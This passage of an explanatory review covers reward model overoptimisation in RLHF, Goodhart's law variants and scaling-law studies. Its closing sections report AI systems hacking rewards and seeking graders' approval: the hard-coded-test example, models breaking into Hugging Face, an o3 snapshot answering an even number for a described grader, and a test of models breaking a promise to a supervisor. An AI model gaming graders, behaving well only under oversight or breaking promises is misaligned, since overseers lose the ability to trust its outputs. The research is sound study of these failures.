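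A reward model is least reliable on outputs unlike anything in its training data, because no comparisons constrain their scores. The Pong policy trained on old comparisons ran into this problem. The reward model still scores such outputs, with no indication that the scores are guesses.

### When a rough ranking is enough

A defender of reward models can still argue that exact scores are unnecessary. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, and training works as long as better outputs score higher on average. InstructGPT's reward model correctly predicted individual choices only about 72% of the time, yet raters chose the resulting policy over GPT-3 85% of the time, and a separate group of raters preferred it at about the same rate. Noisy data are useful too. Stiennon and colleagues found that including low-confidence labels was better than leaving them out, and that excluding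 raters with poor agreement did not help.

An imperfect reward model is still useful when the differences between answers are large and easy to see. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, the original GPT-3 answered that a pumpkin is a strong magnet. Almost any reward model can push a policy away from answers like that, and much of the early improvement from RLHF probably came from doing so. A reward model helps less once the remaining mistakes look like good answers, because raters then give little or no signal about the differences that matter.

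How much a reward model's errors matter in training also depends on what they have in common. A model that is wrong about only 5% of pairs, but always in favour of replies with invented sources, is probably far worse to train on than one that is wrong about 30% with no pattern a policy could learn. This is because inventing sources is easy and a policy can learn to do it everywhere. Average accuracy on ordinary pairs also hides rare errors with severe consequences, such as a high score for dangerous medical advice in a confident tone.

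Finally, a reward model's rough ranking has to stay roughly right as the policy moves away from the outputs that raters compared. Developers measure accuracy on outputs from before training or early in it. A ranking that is good enough to choose among four ordinary replies can still be useless for choosing among replies that a policy has learned to write to score well.

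## How true quality changes as optimisation against a reward model increases

Training a policy harder against a reward model nearly always raises the reward model's score, but the outputs may not get better. Researchers plot true quality against the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the curve tends to rise, flatten out and then fall. Overoptimisation is the falling part, where the score still goes up while true quality goes down. If the score rises a lot and quality rises a little, the gap between them grows, but this is not yet overoptimisation in this sense because further training still improves the outputs.

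### Early evidence

The Pong policy that kept up endless volleys without scoring was an early case of this problem. Christiano and colleagues had generated the 5,500 comparisons for that test automatically from the game's score, so careless raters did not cause the failure. Even perfectly accurate labels don't prevent the problem if they all come from the start of training.

To measure how summary quality changes with optimisation, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked raters to compare their summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, raters liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. One policy in the series reached a KL divergence of 250 nats from its starting point, compared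 with 14 and 18 nats for the final policies.

According to OpenAI, the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of human-written ones. Policies optimised further earned scores that almost no human-written summary had reached. In one post, a 28-year-old wondered whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. An overoptimised policy summarised it as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", and ended with a crude demand to change an unspecified policy that the post never mentions.

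Measures other than learned reward models also have this problem. Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n to select summaries by ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner than with the reward models, and at a much lower level.

Human ratings are too expensive for much more than this, because each point on the curve takes many votes. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used a cheaper check. The researchers split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained policies against the first model and scored the results with the second. The two models' scores agreed early in training but then diverged, with the second model's scores lower. The scores stayed closer together when the reward models were larger. The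 researchers warned that the test is not conclusive, since both reward models could make the same mistakes.

They also noticed that the score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. They explained that when a small change to the policy shifts its output probabilities by ε, the KL divergence changes in proportion to ε², while the average reward changes in proportion to ε because nobody had optimised the starting policy for reward. Later work therefore often uses d, the square root of the KL divergence, as its scale.

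### Replacing people with a gold reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human ratings by taking people out of the experiment:

1. InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters, served as the gold reward model. Its score counted as the true reward by definition.
2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always choosing the one to which it gave the higher score.
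3. The researchers fitted smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing.
4. They optimised against each proxy, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning with PPO, and scored the resulting outputs with the gold model.

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answer a proxy with 12 million parameters picked as the number of samples grew.

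| n | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled reply about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The selected answer was right with ten samples but wrong with a hundred. Gold scores for a single question fluctuate like this, but averages over many questions follow a smooth curve.

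### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues tried various formulas on their measurements and settled on one for each method. They set the average gold reward of the starting policy to zero. The gold reward after optimisation is then

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, a is how much true quality initially improves per unit of d, and b is how quickly that gain shrinks.

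The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b·exp(a/b − 1).

For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats or about 1,400 samples per answer. It returns to zero at d = 5, or 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples per answer. In practice, best-of-n can therefore go past the peak, but not far enough to lose all the gains.

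The curve is also quite flat near the top. When d is half its value at the peak, best-of-n already has three quarters of the maximum gain. In the example, this takes 1.56 nats, or 12 samples. The last quarter takes about 1,400 more samples, and anyone who misjudges where the peak lies risks going past it for very little extra gain.

The peak's position is much more sensitive to b in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak for reinforcement learning is at 7.4 nats. If b falls by a fifth to 0.4, the peak moves to 20 nats and is about a third higher. For best-of-n, the same relative fall in b would move a peak at 6.25 nats to 9.8 nats and raise it by a quarter. A modest improvement in a proxy can therefore allow much more reinforcement learning, but a small error in estimating b also causes a large error in the predicted position of the peak.

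The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, since its slope there is infinite. Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it predicted new data, since many formulas can fit a curve after the fact. The researchers chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The test of the reinforcement learning formula was weaker. The researchers fitted its constants to the early part of each run and extended the curve to the rest, but they had already seen the whole runs when they chose the formula. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which seems to eventually grow roughly in proportion to d.

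Best-of-n improves faster per nat of KL divergence than reinforcement learning and passes its peak at a much smaller divergence, so a KL limit that works for one method doesn't indicate what limit will work for the other. Best-of-n only searches among outputs that the starting policy already produces, whereas each step of reinforcement learning builds on the previous one. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

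### What moves the peak

**Size of the reward model.** Larger proxies gave better results, with b falling smoothly as the number of parameters grew. For reinforcement learning, a hardly changed while b fell, so true quality peaked later and at a higher level.

Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, more data helped, and larger proxies generally improved faster. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Averaged over proxy sizes, the loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons (guessing gives 0.693), 0.684 after four passes through the same 2,000, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000.

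The threshold of 2,000 is unlikely to be universal. In the 2017 robotics experiments, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the real reward, presumably because the criteria for good movement are simpler than those for a good reply. Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models need as much data as small ones before they start to learn, but they mention that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this.

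**Size of the policy.** Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and saw no sign that the larger one found the proxy's flaws sooner. The larger policy gained less because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are limited evidence, however, and newer results suggest the opposite.

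Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied creative writing using language models as judges. Each judge read two stories and wrote which was better, either immediately or after reasoning about them. The judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and had learned from the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. During training, the current policy kept writing new pairs of stories, a judge picked the better story in each pair, and the policy learned from the choice.

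With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached its best gold rating around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320. The two smaller policies peaked near the end of the roughly 460 recorded steps. Raychev and colleagues suggest that the largest policy may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner. But the comparison is in training steps, and a policy could also peak early because it changes more with each step. With judges that gave their verdict immediately, larger policies did better.

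Their results agree with those of Gao and colleagues on reward model size. Training with larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. Overoptimisation was moderate, with policies losing an average of 60 Elo points between their peak and the end of training with the direct judges, and 130 with the reasoning ones. On the usual Elo scale, a 130-point loss means that the peak policy would beat the final one in about 68% of comparisons.

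### How much improvement a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for how a and b depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a rule for the height of the peak instead. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats of KL divergence, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

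The smaller of K and log M limits the improvement. While K is smaller, a larger budget allows more improvement. Once K exceeds log M, the data allow no further improvement, and more optimisation only adds risk.

The proof uses a simplified model in which each possible reply's true reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the starting policy chooses among replies without regard to reward. It uses two separate arguments to put an upper limit on the gain.

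With a budget of K nats, a policy can restrict itself to a set of replies that the starting policy would produce with probability e^(−K). At best, these are the replies with the highest rewards. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, very high rewards are rare, and the average reward can rise by at most σ√(2K). For example, 4.6 nats are enough to select the best 1% of replies, which average 2.7σ above the mean, just under the formula's limit of 3.0σ.

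The other argument concerns the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies and contain no information about the rest, so choosing one of the rest gains nothing on average. Even someone who knew the exact reward of all 2M could do no better than pick the best of them. The highest of 2M draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean. (The full version also allows for the fact that only some of the compared replies suit any given prompt.)

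Aouad and colleagues also showed that a policy can get close to these limits. The method is to compare every pair among about √(2M) replies, which uses all M comparisons and ranks all the replies. Because the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, choosing from so few replies reduces the gain by at most a factor of about √2 when M and K are large. The gain grows at the same rate when the votes are noisy in the way the Bradley-Terry formula assumes.

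Buying more preference data raises the attainable gain only slowly. Squaring the number of comparisons, M, for example from 600 to 360,000, doubles log M and so raises the gain by a factor of only √2, or about 1.4. Doubling a dataset of 300,000 comparisons would add less than 3%. The KL budget should also grow only with log M, which is 12.6 for 300,000 comparisons.

To test the rule, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and fitted proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. For each proxy, they looked for the value of n at which best-of-n gave the highest gold reward on 128 new prompts. They then checked which formula best described how this peak grew with M. The table gives the share of the variation that each formula explained for the smallest proxy with noise-free labels:

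| Peak gain grows with | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The rule also fitted well when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels, and when they replaced best-of-n with an idealised form of reinforcement learning.

The experiment strongly supports slow growth, since √M and M clearly fail to fit. It is weaker evidence for √(log M), because log M fits almost as well for the smallest proxy and slightly better once the labels are noisy. The larger proxies favour √(log M) more clearly. The difference matters for forecasts, because if the gain were proportional to log M, squaring the amount of data would double the gain instead of multiplying it by about 1.4. The fitted curves also include a free constant, so the factor of 1.4 is a theoretical prediction, not a measured ratio. The search stopped at n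 = 8,192, or about 8 nats, so any proxy that was still improving there has a higher peak than the one recorded. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or by training a policy.

The theory limits the height of the peak in true reward but doesn't predict a fall after it. The ideal proxy in the proof gives every reply outside the data an average score, so optimisation doesn't push the policy towards those replies, and the true reward levels off. A real network may give such replies high scores, in which case further optimisation lowers the true reward.

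### Methods without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that direct preference optimisation (DPO) leads to overoptimisation even though it has no separate reward model. They used DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data, with seven settings of the penalty β for each. They then asked GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

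With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the penalty was weak, most of the largest models performed best a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, then got worse during the rest of it. The smallest model showed signs of overoptimisation almost immediately. IPO was the most resistant to overoptimisation, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline.

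The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore confirm the rise and fall but don't determine the exact shape of the curve.

These methods can fail in a way of their own. Their loss depends only on how much the policy has raised the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, so the policy can lower the loss while making both replies less likely and other replies more likely. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a dataset with two contradictory comparisons, one favouring reply A and the other favouring reply B. A policy that produces A and B half the time each has the lowest possible loss, but so does a policy that always produces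 a third reply, C, which appears in neither comparison.

A developer who watches only the usual training statistics can't see when a policy's true quality starts to fall. With DPO and SLiC, a policy's win rate had almost no relation to how well its implied rewards predicted the human choices.

### A gold model is not a person

In all the experiments with a gold model or GPT-4, the quality measure is itself a neural network, and a proxy may learn another network's preferences more easily than a person's. Researchers try to allow for this by making the gold model much larger than the proxy. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the difference in size simulates human preferences being too complex for a finite network to capture. This helps, but a larger network may still have many of the same weaknesses as a smaller one. The gold model may then overrate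 the same outputs as the proxy, in which case the experiment understates the loss of true quality.

The studies themselves show signs of this. In the riddle example, the gold model scored "a pothole" higher than "a sponge". In one setting that Raychev and colleagues examined, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated snapshot began with the same line, which anyone reading a few in a row would notice. The researchers also used a different language model to check their main finding, that direct judges usually train better policies than reasoning judges. It chose the stories from policies trained with direct judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is hardly distinguishable from chance.

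A gold model also leaves out the difference between what raters choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. The labels in their experiment are right by definition, but real raters have blind spots, and a policy can exploit those as well as the reward model's errors.

The gold model's errors could also exaggerate the fall, since heavily optimised outputs are unlike its training data too, and it may give a good but unusual answer a low score. Overall, though, its errors seem more likely to understate the fall, because optimisation selects outputs that the proxy model overrates, and the gold model is a similar network that will probably tend to overrate them as well.

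The rise and fall is real, because it also appeared in the summarisation study, which used human raters instead of a gold model. But the values of a and b, the threshold of 2,000 comparisons and the position of the peak all depend on the models and tasks in the experiment. To find the peak in a real training run, developers can save snapshots of the policy as it trains and pay people to compare them. This finds the point where raters' approval is highest, but approval can keep rising after the answers have stopped getting more correct.

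## Why optimising an imperfect measure makes it worse as a measure

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people now know Goodhart's law in a shorter form: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. One example is how true quality rises and then falls during training against a reward model. But the law covers several mechanisms, some of which never make the outputs worse.

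*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants of the law. In all of them, optimisation breaks the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy.

| Variant | Why the proxy stops tracking the goal | Example with a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for high scores also selects for errors in the output's favour | The top-scoring reply out of 100 is good, but it also got lucky with the network's errors |
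| Extremal | Very high scores lie in a region where the old relationship doesn't hold | Ordinary replies with more sources are better, but a policy that adds a source to every sentence runs out of real ones |
| Causal | Proxy and goal go together without the proxy causing the goal | Good replies are longer because they contain more information, and padding adds only length |
| Adversarial | An agent with goals of its own exploits the proxy | A policy works out what the reward model looks for and produces that, whatever the user asked for |

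### Selecting for luck as well as quality

Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. If an output scores 2 points above average, the best guess is that 1 point comes from quality and 1 from error. In general, the real share of any gain in score is

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of error)

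This is one half here, and it would be one fifth if the error had four times the variance.

If the true reward has a standard deviation of 1, the top 1% of outputs by score have an average score of 3.8 and an average true reward of 1.9. Selecting the top 1% by true reward directly would give an average of 2.7. Only half of the apparent gain is real, but stricter selection always increases the average true reward.

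Selecting outputs for high proxy scores makes the proxy a worse measure of the true reward. Its correlation with the true reward is 0.71 across all outputs but only 0.30 within the top 1% by proxy score, because those outputs have similar scores and still differ a good deal in quality.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, describes it as the easiest to correct for and recommends using Bayes' rule. In the example, this means halving every score, which gives a forecast that is right on average but doesn't change which output ranks first. The correction changes the choice only if some scores are more reliable than others. A score of 3 with an error variance of 1 implies an expected true reward of 1.5, while a score of 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25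 implies 2.0, so the output with the lower score is the better choice.

Causal Goodhart can look much like regressional Goodhart from outside, because in both the score can go up while quality goes up by less or not at all. Gao and colleagues, who give the example of length, expected it to behave this way in their experiments. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the causal variant for interventions, as opposed to selection among things that already exist. Best-of-n sampling picks among replies that the starting policy would have written anyway, and the long ones often are more informative. Reinforcement learning changes how the policy writes, so it can produce longer replies without the information that used to come with length.

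### What makes the true reward fall

If the proxy and true reward are jointly normal, the expected true reward is a linear function of the proxy, so it can't first rise and then fall as the proxy increases. That can happen only if the relationship changes at high proxy scores.

Optimisation can make a reward model a worse measure of quality by pushing the policy's outputs outside the range that the reward model learned from. Suppose the training data contain replies of 50 to 300 words, and the true quality of a reply of L hundred words is L − L²/8. Over that range a straight line explains about 98% of the variation in quality, so a reward model that learns "longer is better" does very well on test replies of similar length. But true quality peaks at 400 words and falls back to zero at 800, while the straight line keeps rising. Manheim and Garrabrant call this "model insufficiency", where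 the formula for quality is the same everywhere but the reward model has learned a simpler one that fitted the training data well enough.

They distinguish it from a change of regime, where the relationship itself changes beyond some point. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. The invented sources in the table are similar, since the link between sources and quality holds only while the sources are real. Ordinary data doesn't show where the relationship will break, and "Embedded Agency" notes that such sharp changes are harder to anticipate than the regressional effect.

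Another cause is that reward models ignore some features. A reward model that doesn't register whether a reply contains a necessary warning does not reward the policy for keeping it. This does no harm until the policy can score higher by filling the space with something else, and then training removes the warning.

The true reward can also fall when errors are occasionally enormous, even if they are unrelated to quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error with different distributions. Normally distributed errors produce only a very weak Goodhart effect. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common than hugely good outputs, and the proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

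A crude illustration shows how this works. Suppose the reward model's score is exact, except that one output in 10,000 triggers a bug that adds somewhere between 100 and 1,000 points regardless of quality. The true reward has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-n then gives:

| n | Chance that at least one sample triggers the bug | Average true reward of the chosen output |
|---|---|---|
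| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | more than 99.9% | 0.0 |

At n = 1,000 the proxy is excellent. At n = 100,000 it is no better than picking an output at random.

A KL penalty discourages unusual outputs, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that it doesn't rule this out when errors have heavy tails. A policy can usually behave exactly like the starting policy but, with a small probability ε, draw from the outputs whose error exceeds t points. If the starting policy produces such outputs with probability p, the new policy gains roughly εt points or more, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is at most ε × log(1/p).

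If errors above t have a probability of 1/t², then t = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.001 raise the score by about 1,000 points for a penalty of at most 0.028 nats. The average true reward doesn't change, because the errors are independent of quality. The policy can therefore get a practically unlimited score for almost no penalty, without improving. This doesn't work if the errors are normally distributed, because log(1/p) then grows with the square of t and the penalty soon exceeds the gain in score.

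Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of some actual reward models and found them consistent with light tails. Their result therefore shows what a KL penalty can't guarantee, but it probably doesn't explain the falls in quality that researchers have measured so far. Unfamiliar outputs and ignored features are more likely explanations.

### Three outputs, worked through

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example that can be calculated by hand. In this slightly simplified version, a starting policy has three possible outputs, A, B and C. The proxy score is weighted 60% on true value and 40% on a spurious feature, such as an authoritative tone, that only C has.

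| Output | Starting probability | True value | Spurious feature | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.64 |

As with any KL penalty, the optimal policy weights each starting probability by exp(score/β), where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. For β = 0.1, the weights are 0.49 × exp(5.4) = 108.5 for A, 17.9 for B and 12.0 for C. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 78%, 13% and 9%. Repeating this for smaller values of β gives:

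| β | Probability of C | Mean proxy score | Mean true value | Correlation of proxy and true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 | −0.75 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 | −1.00 |

At first the policy improves, mostly by producing A instead of B. C also becomes more common, but it starts out so rare that this hardly matters. C scores 0.1 more than A, so training multiplies the odds of C relative to A by exp(0.1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 0.1 and 148 at β = 0.02. A started out 24.5 times as likely as C, so C becomes more likely than A once β drops below about 0.03.

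The last column is perhaps the most useful because it shows that the proxy stops being informative well before the outputs become worse than they were at the start. A developer who tests the proxy on the starting policy's outputs finds a correlation of 0.82 and has good reason to trust the proxy. By β = 0.1, when the true value is close to its maximum, the correlation has almost vanished, because optimisation has already used the easy distinction between A and B and the remaining differences are mostly between A and C.

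Best-of-n has the same problem here. The chosen sample's average true value falls from 0.84 with four samples to 0.47 with a hundred, because a hundred samples will usually include at least one C.

### Does every proxy fail if pushed far enough?

Examples like this suggest a general argument that any imperfect proxy does harm under enough optimisation pressure. It needs four premises:

1. The proxy differs from the true reward in more than its scale and zero point.
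2. The output with the highest proxy score isn't the best one.
3. The policy can produce that output, and training will find it.
4. That output is worse than what the policy produced before training.

Premise 1 is true of practically every reward model, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) showed that it causes a lot of trouble by itself. The paper defines a proxy as unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. If policies may mix outputs in any proportions, a proxy meets this condition only when it or the true reward is constant, or when the two differ only in scale and zero point.

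Even a proxy that ranks every output correctly can give a worse policy a higher average score. Suppose outputs A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 10 and proxy scores of 0, 9 and 10. A policy that produces C 80% of the time and A otherwise averages 8 on both measures. A policy that always produces B has a higher proxy score, 9, but a true reward of only 1. This happens because the proxy exaggerates how good B is, and averages depend on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order.

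This does not establish premise 2, however. Complete optimisation in this example ends with C, which is best by both measures. If training could only choose between always A, always B and always C, the proxy would be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that useful unhackable proxies always exist when policies are deterministic or when there are finitely many to choose from. Their impossibility result means that a higher proxy score can't guarantee a better policy, but it doesn't show that further optimisation must eventually do harm.

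Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) come closer to that conclusion in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, but the proxy includes only some of them. An optimiser therefore has an incentive to keep taking resources from the attributes the proxy leaves out.

Suppose a reply has a fixed length, divided between explanation (share a) and warnings (share b). Its true value is log a + log b, so both matter, and adding to either helps most when there is little of it. The proxy counts only the explanation.

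| Share of explanation | True value |
|---|---|
| 20% | −1.83 |
| 50% | −1.39 |
| 90% | −2.41 |
| 99% | −4.62 |

Moving from 20% to 50% helps, but going any further hurts, and the harm grows without limit as the last warnings disappear. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out the conditions under which endless optimisation of an incomplete proxy drives the true value arbitrarily low. The result depends on those conditions. If losing the last warning did only a small, fixed amount of harm, the total damage would be limited. If the reply could be longer, the explanation wouldn't have to displace anything. They also found that the person does better when the proxy can refer to everything in the world, including attributes it would otherwise leave out, or when the person can revise the proxy along the way.

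The general argument holds when its premises are true, but premises 2 to 4 need checking in each case. There are also objections to drawing practical conclusions from it.

Developers don't have to optimise a proxy to its limit. In the three-output example, every β down to about 0.05 gives a better policy than the one before training, and the measured curves for reward models also rise before they fall. A developer who stops in time keeps the gains, but needs evidence other than the proxy score to know when to stop.

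Errors can also help when they correlate with quality. If a reward model overrates good replies more than bad ones, optimising for its mistakes still leads to good replies. When the true reward and the error are jointly normal, the true reward rises on average with the proxy as long as the true reward's variance plus its covariance with the error is positive. Errors that favour bad outputs strongly enough to reverse this would make the proxy misleading from the start, and an ordinary accuracy test would probably catch them. The errors to worry about are those whose relationship with quality changes as the policy changes.

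More surprisingly, some errors make training work better than the true reward would. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied policy gradient methods, the family of algorithms that includes PPO. In the simplest version of their model, training increases the log of an output's weight at the rate

probability of the output × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

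Suppose a policy produces a mediocre output worth 0.5 on 30% of attempts and the best output, worth 1, on 0.1% of attempts. Everything else is worth 0, so the average is 0.151. Training reinforces each output at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its value exceeds the average. This rate is 0.3 × 0.349 = 0.105 for the mediocre output and 0.001 × 0.849 = 0.00085 for the best one, which is more than 120 times slower. The policy therefore comes to produce mostly mediocre outputs and gets stuck there. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay in reaching the best output can be arbitrarily long. If the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre output as 0, only the best output is above average, and the policy moves towards it.

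They also identify errors that hardly matter. Training usually doesn't make an output more likely if its wrong score is below the policy's starting average. The same goes for an output that the starting policy almost never produces, but this guarantee covers only a fixed amount of training. The output's starting probability has to be below a threshold that shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so a rare output with an inflated score can still take over eventually, as C did in the example where it went from 2% to 86%.

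The theory assumes a simple kind of policy, a single prompt and exact gradients, although the researchers report experiments with language models that support it. The theory gives good reason to doubt that the most accurate proxy is always the best one to train on. It weakens the general argument much less, because the helpful error is scoring a mediocre output too low, whereas overoptimisation comes from scoring a bad output too high.

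### Reward hacking and reward seeking

The effects described so far can occur even when the policy has no information about its reward. In the adversarial variant, the policy uses such information to manipulate the proxy. Gao and colleagues did not expect this in their experiments, because the models of 2022 weren't capable enough to do it. They warned that their scaling laws may no longer hold once models have that ability.

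Manheim and Garrabrant describe a version of this problem in which the people using a measure create their own adversary, by giving others a new goal of scoring well on it. According to a possibly untrue story, the British authorities in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people started breeding cobras to collect it. Training a policy on a reward might also give it the goal of earning reward, but it doesn't have to, since a policy can learn behaviour that earns reward without representing the reward itself.

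Researchers therefore distinguish between two things. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high proxy reward in a way the designers did not intend. Reward seeking means acting on a belief about what the grader will reward, whether or not the resulting behaviour is what the designers wanted. (A grader is whatever scores the output, such as a reward model, a test or a monitor.) Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of every combination:

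| Case | Reward hacking? | Reward seeking? |
|---|---|---|
| A boat in a racing game spins in circles to collect points | Yes | No, it has no concept of a reward |
| A model sees that it could hard-code the answers to a program's tests, expects a grader to notice, and refrains | No | Yes |
| A model sees the same opportunity, concludes that cheating would score higher, and cheats | Yes | Yes |
| A model solves the programming task as intended without thinking about reward | No | No |

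The two well-behaved models in the table produce the same code, so nobody can tell them apart by reading it, but they would behave differently in other situations. Meinke, a researcher at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, argues that a competent reward seeker behaves well under oversight and badly once it predicts that graders are absent, imperfect or easy to fool. Meinke's example is an incident in which models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Training had surely never rewarded this, so Meinke thinks the models got the idea from a general pursuit of high scores.

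### Testing what a model wants from its grader

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it is seeking reward. In one test, a user asked a snapshot of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from late in training for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4. But a model can also act on beliefs about a grader without writing them down, or write about a grader and then ignore it.

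Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about their grader and observed whether their behaviour changed too. The method has three steps:

1. A set of made-up documents, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks, describes a grader that rewards one style of code and an opposing authority that prefers another. For example, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and OpenAI's leadership wants ordinary for-loops. A matching set reverses the two preferences.
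2. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
3. Both copies do the same tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses list comprehensions.

The grader gap is the rate in the copy whose grader rewards list comprehensions minus the rate in the other copy. If the rates were 70% and 20%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership instead would have a negative gap.

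The result is informative because the documents also describe an opposing authority. If they mentioned only a grader that likes list comprehensions, a model might use more of them because the documents had brought them up, or because it assumed that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues' *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a post about the same study, explains why the researchers didn't simply put the grader's preference in the prompt. Capable models are suspicious of such claims, and some treated them as a test and picked the user's side because they expected the test to reward that.

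The researchers applied the method to several snapshots from a run of reinforcement learning that trained o3's capabilities, without any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations and three style features, the average gap in favour of the grader grew from early snapshots to late ones. Gaps between other authorities, such as users against the leadership, stayed small or changed comparatively little. If late snapshots had only learned the documents better, those gaps should have grown too, so the change seems specific to graders. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

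Preferences about loops are harmless, so the study also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

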